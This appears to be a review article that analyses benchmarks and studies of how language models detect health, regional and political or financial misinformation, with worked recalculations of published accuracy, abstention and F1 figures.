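In the most widely reported health test of 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Driven Chatbots and Medical Misinformation*, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions each to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The chatbots answered questions such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" instead of labelling claims, and a single answer can contain a dozen statements. Experts judged what might happen to a reader who acted on each answer. The results are therefore not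 comparable with accuracy or F1, and they don't show how often a chatbot would mislabel a health claim.

The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, with ten on each. Closed questions usually had one correct answer, while open ones asked for a list. Two experts per subject rated each answer as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay reader without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. The raters also looked for false balance, in which an answer presents a settled question as a debate.

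| Type of question | Non-problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 75 | 41 | 9 |
| Open | 51 | 34 | 40 |
| All | 126 | 75 | 49 |

Highly problematic answers made up 19.6 percent of the total, the "fifth" reported in headlines. The share was 32 percent for open questions and 7 percent for closed ones.

Results also differed widely by subject. Tiller and colleagues report z-scores, in which a positive number means the answers were worse than expected if the subjects were alike. Answers were best on vaccines (−2.57) and cancer (−2.12), followed by stem cells (+1.25), athletic performance (+3.74) and nutrition (+4.35). Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, writes in ScienceAlert that about a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic. Since 124 of all 250 answers (50 percent) were problematic, about two-thirds of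 the answers on the other three subjects must have been problematic.

Eickhoff attributes the difference to the large, well-organised bodies of research on vaccines and cancer and the conflicting advice on nutrition and fitness. That is plausible, but the study's design can't confirm it. Different experts rated each subject, so the nutrition raters may have been stricter. Each subject's 50 answers also come from only ten questions, so one question that every chatbot answered badly would raise the subject's rate by 10 percentage points. The sample questions in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) also seem to vary in difficulty. "Are hepatitis B vaccines effective?" has a well-established answer, while "Will women ever beat men in an elite marathon?" requires a forecast.

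The chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality (p = 0.566). Grok gave 29 problematic answers, 58 percent of its total. BMJ Group describes all 29 as highly problematic, but Grok's z-score for highly problematic answers was 2.07, which corresponds to about 15 answers.

BMJ Group also reports that the answers contained few caveats. However, the number that recommended a medical expert ranged from 28 of ChatGPT's 50 answers to 44 of Gemini's (Ticong, 2026, *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*).

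The audit is limited as evidence about today's chatbots because the researchers ran it in February 2025 and worded the questions to push the models towards bad advice. Hedrih lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from 2022. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer products on questions about a wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. None of the 44 answers met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. Newer models may be better, but there is also less misinformation about wrist injuries than about diets.

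Detectors also seem to do worse on longer material. *RELIANCE* (2026) found that most language models did much worse when asked whether a whole video about reproductive health contained misinformation than when asked to check one claim from it. Tests on single claims may therefore overestimate how well a system will judge whole posts and videos.

### Health claims beside general claims

PUBHEALTH, the best-known large set of health claims, comes from *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (2020). Its 11,832 claims come from fact-checking websites, Reuters and Associated Press health headlines, and a site that reviewed health news. Each is labelled true, false, unproven or mixture. The news agency headlines are probably mostly true, so a classifier could learn to label claims true because of their style, as classifiers did on ISOT.

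Researchers often remove the most difficult health claims before testing. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) tested seven language models on PUBHEALTH after discarding every claim labelled "mixture" or "unproven", and dropped answers such as "unknown". It grouped claims into abortion, health, politics, news and Covid-19, so its results can't show whether claims about cancer are harder to check than claims about nutrition. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) cut HealthFC from 750 claims to 327 by leaving out those labelled "not enough information".

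*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) kept all 750 HealthFC claims and ran the same systems on 500 general claims from AVeriTeC. Its OpenFC model is a small language model trained to decide when to search, open a page or stop. MiroThink is a general search agent, and DEFAME is a fact-checking system built here on GPT-5.1. In each cell below, the first number is for AVeriTeC and the second for HealthFC, in percent. The last three columns give recall for each label.

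| System | Accuracy | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no search | 53 / 61 | 85 / 84 | 50 / 30 | 23 / 60 |
| GPT-5.4 with search | 77 / 56 | 82 / 80 | 90 / 50 | 20 / 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 61 / 29 | 66 / 83 | 69 / 31 | 26 / 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no search | 59 / 45 | 81 / 78 | 61 / 34 | 14 / 32 |
| MiroThink with search | 73 / 43 | 58 / 48 | 93 / 22 | 10 / 46 |
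| DEFAME | 60 / 56 | 47 / 52 | 72 / 39 | 55 / 63 |
| OpenFC | 75 / 57 | 75 / 90 | 89 / 64 | 11 / 40 |

Always answering "not enough information" would be right on 56.4 percent of HealthFC. Only two systems in the table do better, GPT-5.4 without search by 5 points and OpenFC by 1 point.

Averaged over the three labels that both datasets share, the F1 of GPT-5.4 with search is lower on HealthFC (55.8) than on AVeriTeC (63.6). Its macro-F1 over all labels is higher on HealthFC (55.8, against 48.5 on AVeriTeC) because AVeriTeC has a fourth label, "conflicting evidence", on which the model's F1 is only 3.3.

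The clearest weakness is on refuted claims, where every system does worse on health. Some of the gap could come from systems reading published fact-checks of the AVeriTeC claims, or from OpenFC's training on other claims from that dataset. Neither explains MiroThink's drop from 93 to 22 percent, since Wang and colleagues blocked its access to fact-checking sites and did not train it. One possible cause is that a trial finding no benefit can count as a refutation or as too little evidence, depending on its size and quality. The paper doesn't report which wrong label the systems chose.

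Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 24 points on AVeriTeC but lowered it by 6 on HealthFC. With search, the model correctly labeled 25 more of the 125 refuted health claims but 59 fewer of the claims that experts had left undecided. Web pages about a remedy often present its effects as more certain than the trials do, which may explain the drop.

Claude's accuracy of 29 percent may be partly due to mismatched labels. Its precision and recall imply that it gave one of HealthFC's three verdicts on only about 610 of the 750 claims. Its remaining answers were probably "conflicting evidence". HealthFC doesn't have that label, and uses "not enough information" for any claim without conclusive evidence in clinical trials. If all of the remaining answers had counted as correct, Claude's accuracy would have been about 48 percent, still below that of giving the same verdict on every claim.

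Wang and colleagues don't divide HealthFC by subject. The tests that cover a single subject also cover a single platform. *Beyond Binary Detection* compared 21 language models on 390 Reddit posts about cancer and chose GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, each with an F1 of about 0.89. On Portuguese WhatsApp messages about vaccines, *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) reports a macro-F1 near 0.74 for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, about the same as the best word-based classifiers. The two studies also differ in language, platform and labelling rules, so their scores don't show that vaccine misinformation is harder to detect than cancer misinformation. On Weibo, MDFEND scored higher on health than on any other topic.

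The base rate of misinformation also varies by health topic. *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models* cites earlier work in which misinformation reached 87 percent for subjects such as smoking products and opioids, compared with 43 percent for vaccines and 40 percent for diseases such as cancer. A detector that used the subject as a shortcut could flag sound advice on quitting smoking as misinformation.

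### Passing a false cure or flagging sound advice

Suppose two detectors check 100 health claims, of which 30 are false cures and 70 are sound advice.

| Detector | False cures passed | Sound advice flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 85% |
| B | 3 | 12 | 85% |

If passing a false cure does more harm than flagging sound advice, B is the better detector on this test. That can change if false cures make up a different share of the claims checked in actual use. At the same error rates, among 1,000 claims of which only 50 are false cures, A passes 20 false cures and flags 41 pieces of sound advice, while B passes 5 and flags 163. B catches 15 more false cures but wrongly flags 122 more pieces of sound advice, so it is better only if passing a false cure does more than about eight times as much harm as flagging sound advice.

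On HealthFC, GPT-5.4 with search and DEFAME both got 419 of the 750 claims right. GPT-5.4 recognised 162 of the 202 supported claims and DEFAME only 104. But their precision and recall imply that GPT-5.4 also marked about 148 claims "supported" that the experts had refuted or left undecided, compared with about 43 for DEFAME. DEFAME is therefore the better choice for screening advertisements for remedies.

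Published results often allow this comparison. *TrumorGPT* (2025) reports that its health fact-checker correctly identifies 92 percent of false statements and 85 percent of true ones. If 50 of 1,000 claims were false, it would catch 46 of them and wrongly flag about 142 true ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. The two models chosen in *Beyond Binary Detection* catch 98 percent of the misinformation, but their F1 of 0.89 implies that nearly one in five flagged posts was something else, such as a patient's question or personal story.

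A detector that outputs a probability can take the costs into account directly. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, and let passing a false claim do *c* times as much harm as flagging a true one. The expected harm is *pc* from passing the claim and 1 − *p* from flagging it, so flagging is better when

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If passing a false claim is as bad as flagging a true one, the detector should flag claims whose probability of being false is above 0.5. If passing a false claim is eight times as bad, the cut-off falls to 0.11. A platform could reasonably use a low cut-off for cancer cures and 0.5 for claims about ice baths, but only if the detector's probabilities are accurate within each subject.

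The value of *c* is not necessarily large. People act on false reassurance. In a West Health-Gallup survey reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026), 14 percent of those who used AI for health information said it had led them not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen. But wrongly flagging sound advice can also keep people from care if the advice is to vaccinate a child or go to hospital. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes chatbots that left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage. A detector that flagged a correct post about those precautions as false would keep the same information from patients.

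## Claims from six world regions

A language model without search can use only what its training text contained about a place, and a model with search can find only what somebody has published. In 2025, Coelho and colleagues tested how much these limits affect fact-checking. They used Global-Liar, a set of 600 short statements with 100 from each of six regions, half true and half false. In this section, a domain is one of those regions or a larger group of countries.

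GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 could answer "true", "false" or "unclear". The researchers tested them under three conditions:

| What the model had | Main results |
|---|---|
| The statement alone | Sonnet: 84.8% overall, 97% on North America, 66% on Africa |
| A Wikipedia search | GPT-4o: 32.8% overall |
| The right article | Every model: 97% or more in every region |

Sonnet's 84.8 percent score alone implies that it would miss about 15 of the 100 African statements, but Sonnet missed 34. The sampling error on the African score is about 5 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 31 points.

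Searching Wikipedia widened, in absolute terms, the gap between Sonnet's score on African claims and its scores elsewhere. For GPT-4o, the gap widened in relative terms, so the African score became a smaller fraction of the scores elsewhere. Coelho and colleagues attribute this to a general encyclopaedia containing too little about region-specific claims.

The near-perfect scores with the right article show that the models can use articles about Africa as well as articles about North America. This doesn't mean they assess ordinary evidence equally well for every region, because the right article for a false statement is presumably the fact-check that debunked it. A model can copy the verdict from a fact-check, as the models in DeVerna and colleagues' test could.

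### What "unclear" does to the scores

GPT-4o scored 32.8 percent, worse than guessing would, because Coelho and colleagues counted "unclear" as wrong. It gave a verdict on only 204 of the 600 statements, and 197 of those verdicts were right. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) defines two other ways to score abstentions. Selective accuracy leaves them out, and abstention-friendly accuracy counts them as acceptable answers. The last row below shows how GPT-4o would have scored if it had tossed a coin whenever it was unsure.

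| Treatment of the 396 "unclear" answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 197 / 600 | 32.8% |
| Left out (selective accuracy) | 197 / 204 | 96.6% |
| Acceptable (abstention-friendly accuracy) | (197 + 396) / 600 | 98.8% |
| Replaced by coin tosses | (197 + 198) / 600 | 65.8% |

Guessing by coin toss would double the published score but add about 198 wrong verdicts, so a leaderboard that used this score would reward guessing.

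GPT-4o gave only seven wrong verdicts with Wikipedia, so wrong verdicts can account for at most 7 points of the difference between any two regions. The rest of any larger gap must come from "unclear" answers. GPT-4o was therefore mostly leaving African statements unjudged rather than misjudging them. An "unclear" answer tells a user in Ghana nothing, but it is better than a confident error, and the remedy is better evidence.

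The same reading may not hold for the 66 percent Sonnet scored without help, because that score counts both "unclear" and wrong verdicts as misses and doesn't show how many of the 34 misses were of each kind.

Selective accuracy alone would also be misleading, because it favours models that skip hard claims. Research on selective prediction, which *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) applies to fact-checking, studies the trade-off between answering more claims and making fewer mistakes. A regional comparison therefore needs both the share of claims answered and the accuracy on those answers for each region.

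### The first results on the same statements

In *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) built the dataset and tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on it, without search. Their regional scores cover only the 300 statements (50 per region) from before September 2021, when the models' training data ended. Answers of "unclear" again count as wrong.

| Region | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Average of four versions |
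|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 96% | 88% | 86% |
| Asia-Pacific | 82% | 82% | 77% |
| Europe | 86% | 78% | 75% |
| Latin America | 86% | 76% | 70% |
| Middle East | 76% | 76% | 68% |
| Africa | 64% | 48% | 58% |

GPT-4 seems to have become much worse on Africa in three months. Mirza and colleagues trace its overall decline to the June version's habit of calling true statements "unclear", and their counts for all regions support this:

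| | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Accuracy | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 245 | 27 | 28 | 81.7% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4, June | 224 | 22 | 54 | 74.7% | 91.1% |

The June version gave fewer wrong verdicts and was slightly more accurate when it answered. Africa's drop from 64 to 48 percent means eight fewer right answers. Most of those probably became "unclear", though the paper doesn't give the counts by region.

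Mirza and colleagues also made the models choose between "true" and "false", and concluded that forcing a decision has no benefit. Their comparison doesn't support this, because it sets a model's forced answers on statements it had found unclear against its free answers on all the others, which were presumably easier. For the March version of GPT-4, the F1 scores were 78 percent on the forced answers and 91 percent on the free ones. Adding the forced answers would have raised the published accuracy, since the unclear statements had previously received no credit. Whether the extra right answers justify the extra wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does.

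### How far to trust the regional gap

Mirza and colleagues took the false statements in Global-Liar from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP, and the true ones from high-ranking newspapers in each region. No model version called more than three of 150 true statements false. The researchers suggest that many of the newspapers' reports were in the models' training data.

If so, part of the regional gap may reflect how much of each region's press was in the training text. A model trained on little African news would abstain on true African headlines even if it were good at detecting African falsehoods. Separate scores for true and false statements in each region would test this, but the paper gives only combined scores.

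How the regions are grouped matters less. Mirza and colleagues compare a "Global North" of North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific with a "Global South" of Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, while noting that Asia-Pacific includes countries of both kinds. The average gap is 14 points. It would fall to about 12 if Asia-Pacific were moved to the South, and to about 10 if Africa were dropped. The March version of GPT-4 did as well on claims from Latin America as on those from Europe. "Global South" is therefore a poor label for the weakness, which is worst for Africa.

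Mirza and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a right answer. Coming from the Global South multiplied a statement's odds by 0.64, and dating from after the training cut-off multiplied them by 0.50, so a statement's age mattered more than its region. The regression overstates the certainty of these estimates because it treats five runs on the same statement as separate observations, even though those runs nearly always agreed.

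The age of the claims probably matters less in Coelho and colleagues' results. All 600 statements are from 2023 or earlier and the three models are from 2024, so the models' training data could have included the statements and AFP's fact-checks. That makes the 34 misses on Africa more striking, but it also means the scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform on new claims.

### Five thousand claims and nine models

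*Scaling Truth* tests the regional gap on more claims. Qazi and colleagues sampled 5,000 claims that 174 fact-checking organisations had rated plainly true or false, in 47 languages. They gave the claims to nine models, from Llama 2 to OpenAI's o1-preview, without search. Most prompts were the kind an ordinary user might type, such as the claim followed by "Is this true?" in the same language.

Two annotators sorted the claims by region. They grouped each claim by the place it named or, if it only implied a place, by the country of the organisation that had checked it. They set aside universal claims and claims about both the Global North and the Global South. The researchers then drew 1,000 claims for each of the two groups, half of them true.

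Most models did worse on claims from the Global South. Selective accuracy fell by 6.2 to 12.1 percent for five models, including o1-preview and three versions of Llama 2. It fell by 3.9 percent for GPT-4o, which was not statistically significant. The share of claims given a verdict fell by 22 to 28 percent for most of the larger models, including GPT-4o, and by about 12 percent for the two smaller Llama models.

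A rough calculation shows the combined effect of fewer verdicts and lower accuracy. GPT-4o's selective accuracy was 89 percent over the whole dataset, and it gave verdicts on fewer than 40 percent of claims. Suppose a model gives verdicts on 40 of 100 Global North claims with that accuracy, and gets 35.6 right. On 100 Global South claims, it gives a quarter fewer verdicts, or 30, with 3.9 percent lower accuracy, and gets 25.7 right. If "unclear" counts as wrong, its score drops by about 10 points, about 9 of them because it abstains more often.

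Small models are more dangerous because they keep giving verdicts even though they are often wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave a verdict on up to 88 percent of claims, and about 60 percent of those verdicts were correct. It also kept giving verdicts on claims from the Global South, where it was less accurate. Qazi and colleagues worry that organisations with little money will rely on such models, because o1-preview cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims and the smallest models cost less than 10 cents.

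They also suggest that larger models are not necessarily less fair, because o1-preview's verdicts were only 12.4 percent worse on claims from the Global South. That comparison is uncertain because, to save money, they ran o1-preview only with a long English prompt that told it to act as a professional fact-checker, and the prompt may explain some of the difference.

The effects of region and language are also hard to separate in this dataset. The models were less accurate on Portuguese and Hindi claims than on English ones, which probably explains some of the regional gap. Global-Liar avoids most of this problem because its statements are in English, although a fluent speaker translated nearly half of the false Latin American ones.

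### Web search and African languages in 2026

Searching the whole web should turn up more local evidence than searching Wikipedia. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether models will write false articles about different countries, but they also tested a fact-checking step. They collected 440 false claims from fact-checkers in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries. They added 400 true claims from the same sources, which avoids the main weakness of Global-Liar. For each claim, a language model wrote a search query, read the top five results and decided whether the claim was true.

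Accuracy was highest for claims about the United States, especially with searches in English, Arabic or French. For claims about Pakistan, Nepal, Iran and the Arab countries, searching in the local language often worked best, so English searches can apparently miss useful evidence about those places. Searching in Igbo, a Nigerian language with little text on the web, gave poor results for every region.

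The search also made the system too likely to label claims "non-factual". It had only two labels, and it tended to choose this one when the five results neither confirmed nor contradicted a claim, even if the claim was true. True reports with thin local coverage therefore tended to be labelled false. An "unclear" option would have let the system abstain.

A system sometimes misses evidence in the collection it searches, as Usmanova and colleagues found with scientific abstracts. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 18,000 claims in ten African languages and English. Native speakers wrote or translated the claims and marked the sentences that support or refute them.

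The health claims are based on World Health Organization articles that people translated into every language, so each language has the same evidence. Azime and colleagues scored search models by nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant texts appear nearer the top of the results. AfriE5, a search model adapted to African languages, scored 0.298 with English health claims and averaged 0.222 across the African languages. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a general multilingual model, scored 0.184 in English and averaged 0.100 across the African languages. Both models are weak even in English, but the general model loses almost half of its score in the African languages.

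The language models were also unreliable at judging the claims in African languages. Showing them a few worked examples improved one model by up to 43 percent, and further training raised accuracy by up to 26 percent. These large gains from modest effort suggest that part of the weakness comes from neglect of these languages and can be corrected.

Annotators wrote the claims in *AfrIFact* from documents, so it does not test African misinformation as such. The articles in its health half come from an international body, so that half is more informative about language than about region.

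### Benchmarks that barely cover a region

Overall scores on general tests of factual knowledge would rarely reveal a weakness on Africa. *ListQA* (2026), which asks models to recall lists of facts, found that they did worst on African and Asian content. But 78 percent of its items are about North America, so this barely affects its overall score. The models did well on South American content, which also suggests that a single "Global South" score can mislead.

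*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) audited a factuality benchmark and found that 362 of its questions, or 8.4 percent, referred to the Global South. Of these, 117 were about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model could improve its Global South score by learning the founding dates of one country's municipalities.

Not every test finds the expected gap. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found that four models made up statistics about AI more often for Global North countries. It attributes this largely to its scoring, which accepted answers within 10 percent of the true figure, and argues that this favoured countries with small numbers. The argument is only partly convincing, because 10 percent of a small number is also a small margin, although a model can easily guess "none" when the true number of patents is zero.

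Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, asked Llama 3 for similar statistics and found that most of the 30 countries with the highest refusal rates were in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. Hung did not check whether the answers were right, and the rankings are noisy because there were only eight questions per country. Angola is among the 30 countries with the most refusals and also among the 20 with the most numerical answers.

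### Whether the gap has narrowed

On Global-Liar, the gap between the best and worst regions' scores barely changed in a year. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 96 percent on North America and 64 percent on Africa, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97 and 66 percent. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4's scores cover only the older half of the statements.

*Scaling Truth* found that GPT-4o's verdicts were almost as accurate for claims from the Global South as for those from the Global North, though it gave fewer verdicts for the South. The gap between the regions in wrong verdicts may therefore have shrunk faster than the gap in usable answers.

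The 2026 studies show that regional differences persist when systems can search. They don't show whether the strongest current systems still have the problem, because they don't repeat an older test with a newer model, and Khan and colleagues used models from 2024. Rerunning Global-Liar would understate the gap, because Sonnet had only 3 points left to gain on North America. Almost any general improvement would now narrow the gap on those 600 statements, even if it stayed just as wide on harder claims.

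## Political and financial claims in five languages

A detector can be weak on one combination of subject and language, such as financial claims in French, without being weak on finance or French in general. *COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that reports results for each combination separately. It contains 15,992 claims from 2025 about politics and finance, in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese. This section calls each combination a domain, so there are ten domains.

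### From volunteers' notes to labelled claims

The claims come from Community Notes, a feature of X that lets volunteers write short corrections to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note, and X displays it under the post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula that predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

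predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this user is. The algorithm uses past ratings to work out fᵤ and fₙ, the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score.

Suppose two groups of raters are at +1 and −1 on the scale, and μ and iᵤ are zero. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. If both groups rate a note 1, the formula fits with iₙ = 1 and fₙ = 0. If the first group rates it 1 and the second rates it 0, the formula fits with iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0.5, which predicts 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. The second note gets the lower score even if the first group is much larger.

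Singh and colleagues used notes written in 2025 that still had helpful status in late March 2026. The later check matters because Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later lost that status. Singh and colleagues dropped notes about images and videos and kept only those in the five most common languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then sorted the notes by subject, extracted claims from 11,545 pairs of posts and notes, and checked its own output.

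A claim is false if the post asserted it and the note refutes it, and true if the note asserts or confirms it. In one example, a post said that JPMorgan Chase had reported $4.875 billion in silver losses in a regulatory filing on December 27, 2025. The note said that no such filing existed and that the bank's latest filing, from December 8, did not mention silver. The post's statement became a false claim, and the statement that the December 8 filing did not mention silver became a true one.

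True claims therefore come largely from people writing corrections, and false ones from the people they correct. Differences in wording could give detectors a shortcut, although GPT-5.5 had instructions to give both kinds the same level of detail. Aya-Expanse-32B, a 2024 model, had a macro-F1 of 69.9 on claims from 2025 without any evidence. As on ClimateCheck, a score like this could reflect general knowledge, wording or both. Singh and colleagues set aside 12,414 claims for training but did not train a classifier on them, which would have directly tested for the shortcut.

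### Why the test uses the latest claims

The other 3,578 claims form the test set, which holds the most recent claims in each slice so that a detector trained on the earlier claims does not see later stories. All claims from one note stay on the same side of the split. The test set has the last 8 percent of the English political claims but the last 40 percent of the French, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese financial claims. If the claims arrived evenly over the year, the English political claims in the test set would cover roughly December and the others would reach back to August.

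As with AVeriTeC, ordering the claims by date does not prevent models trained on later text from having seen the test claims. Grok 4.3, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2025, according to Oracle's *Use xAI Grok 4.3 in OCI Generative AI* (2026), and most of the test claims had appeared by then.

### Ten scores behind each average

These are macro-F1 scores in percent. The column without search is for Grok with its reasoning mode on.

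| Slice | Test claims | Grok-4.3, no search | Grok-4.3, search | Gemini-2.5-Flash, search | GPT-5-nano, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English politics | 501 | 67.7 | 86.1 | 82.4 | 81.2 |
| Spanish politics | 501 | 66.8 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 74.8 |
| French politics | 500 | 70.7 | 82.5 | 75.6 | 73.3 |
| Japanese politics | 500 | 77.1 | 88.5 | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| Portuguese politics | 501 | 73.2 | 83.0 | 76.6 | 76.2 |
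| English finance | 501 | 69.6 | 83.1 | 75.9 | 74.0 |
| Spanish finance | 134 | 72.4 | 81.8 | 72.9 | 70.0 |
| French finance | 106 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 68.2 | 59.5 |
| Japanese finance | 127 | 78.5 | 92.5 | 92.4 | 83.6 |
| Portuguese finance | 207 | 73.3 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| All | 3,578 | 71.6 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 75.6 |

Web search raised the overall score of all three systems. Reasoning without search lowered the scores of Gemini and two Qwen3 models but raised Grok's from 53.9 to 71.6 and GPT-5-nano's from 38.1 to 54.8. GPT-5-nano's initial score was below the 38.6 it would have received by answering "true" every time.

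Search also widened the gap between each system's best and worst slices. The gap grew from 11 points with reasoning alone to 24 with search for GPT-5-nano, from 15 to 24 for Gemini, and from 12 to 15 for Grok. Search helped least on French finance, where Grok gained 0.3 points, compared with 14 on Japanese finance.

Singh and colleagues conclude that every model without search scored below the weakest one with search, which is true of the overall scores but not of every subset of claims. On French financial claims, GPT-5-nano with search scored 59.5, below both Grok without search (76.7) and the smallest Aya model, which has 8 billion parameters and scored 65.5 without any evidence. These claims are only 3 percent of the test set, so they barely affect the overall scores.

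Scores by subject alone would hide differences between languages. Grok averaged 84.1 on political claims and 83.2 on financial claims across the five languages, but it did better on finance in Japanese. GPT-5-nano and Gemini also did better on finance in Japanese, and did worse on it in every other language.

Singh and colleagues don't explain why scores on French and Japanese financial claims differ so much, and some of the gap may be chance because both samples are small. The Japanese claims seem easier even without evidence, since Gemini scored 81.6 on them without search or reasoning. One is that agriculture is not classified as a primary industry in Japan, which can be refuted without recent news. But a published French example, that self-employed people in France pay nothing towards their pensions or social security, looks no harder.

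### Giving models the notes' own sources

In a second test, the three systems with web search also received the links cited in the note behind each claim, and they could still search for other pages. The table compares the results with those from ordinary search. The hit ratio measures how much the websites a system cites overlap with those cited in helpful notes.

| | Links per claim | Claims with at least one link | Hit ratio | Change in macro-F1 |
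|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1.0 → 1.4 | 53% → 73% | 0.13 → 0.56 | +1.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.8 → 2.5 | 99% → 75% | 0.04 → 0.02 | −0.7 |
| Grok-4.3 | 21.9 → 13.9 | 99% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.94 | +2.0 |

GPT-5-nano and Grok each improved on eight of the ten slices, and their overall gains were statistically significant, while Gemini's overall loss was not significant. Individual slices changed much more than the averages. GPT-5-nano gained 5.2 points on Portuguese politics, Grok lost 4.5 on Spanish finance, and Gemini lost 8.2 on Japanese finance, or about ten of the 127 claims in that slice.

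Singh and colleagues attribute the results to the sources each system consults. Writers of English notes often cite official sites such as congress.gov and news outlets such as Reuters. GPT-5-nano normally cites very little, and the links led it to cite more. Grok cites about 22 pages per claim, many from social platforms, and the links led it to cite fewer. Both systems' choice of websites became more like the note writers', and both improved. Gemini mostly cites Google search pages, YouTube and Reddit, and the links made it search less without changing where it looked.

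This account is plausible but is based on only three systems. A system's hit ratio rises automatically when it cites links it has just received, so the increase shows that GPT-5-nano and Grok used the links but doesn't show that they became better at choosing sources. Gemini's low ratio may partly reflect how its citations are recorded, since the address of a Google results page doesn't identify the article Gemini read.

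The results for each subject and language also fit this explanation poorly. If Gemini lost accuracy because it searched less, the loss should be largest where it cut back most. It cut back least on Japanese finance, from 3.8 links per claim to 3.0, yet its score fell furthest there. GPT-5-nano's share of claims with a link rose most on Spanish finance, from 51 to 81 percent, but its score there hardly changed.

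The gains are surprisingly small, given that the labels come from the notes that cite these links. Gold evidence raised the accuracy of the Llama models in Usmanova and colleagues' tests by 14 to 22 points, though the search it was compared with was much weaker. Live web search may already find most of what the note writers found, and some of the links may be behind paywalls or logins. Singh and colleagues propose using notes to train a small model that would suggest sources for new claims. Since having the actual links added at most 2 points, such a model would probably have limited room to help, at least for these three systems.

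Other studies have also found that search-enabled language models choose different sources from ordinary search engines. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that 37 percent of the websites in the language models' results are absent from ordinary search results. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, compared four language models with three search engines on 1,901 news events in nine countries. For people searching in their own country and language, 41.3 percent of the news that search engines returned was domestic, and the language models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower.

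That study didn't measure accuracy, but it suggests a difference that CommunityFact's slices can't show, because the Spanish slices combine claims about Spain with claims about Latin America. A system that relies on foreign coverage might do well on one group and badly on the other.

A benchmark can reduce the effect of source choice by fixing the sources in advance. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,913 Japanese claims taken from language models' answers to questions about misleading social media content. All six models tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, and the overall score does not show this gap.

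### What the notes leave out

X displays only a small share of the notes that volunteers write. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that 8.3 percent of notes reached helpful status and 87.7 percent never received enough agreement either way. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, cite a report in which 74 percent of accurate notes about election misinformation failed to win enough agreement. CommunityFact therefore includes only political claims on which people with opposing views could agree. More divisive claims may be harder for a detector, so the political scores probably overstate how well detectors handle political claims in general.

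The standard for a helpful note also varies by language. X uses different scoring models in non-English communities and newer areas, partly so that notes there can reach helpful status more easily. In Stewart and colleagues' data, from September 2024 to June 2025, 7.8 percent of notes were rated helpful in English, 9.2 percent in Spanish, 11.2 percent in French, 11.6 percent in Japanese and 13.0 percent in Portuguese. Differences in detector results between slices could partly reflect how carefully volunteers vetted the labels.

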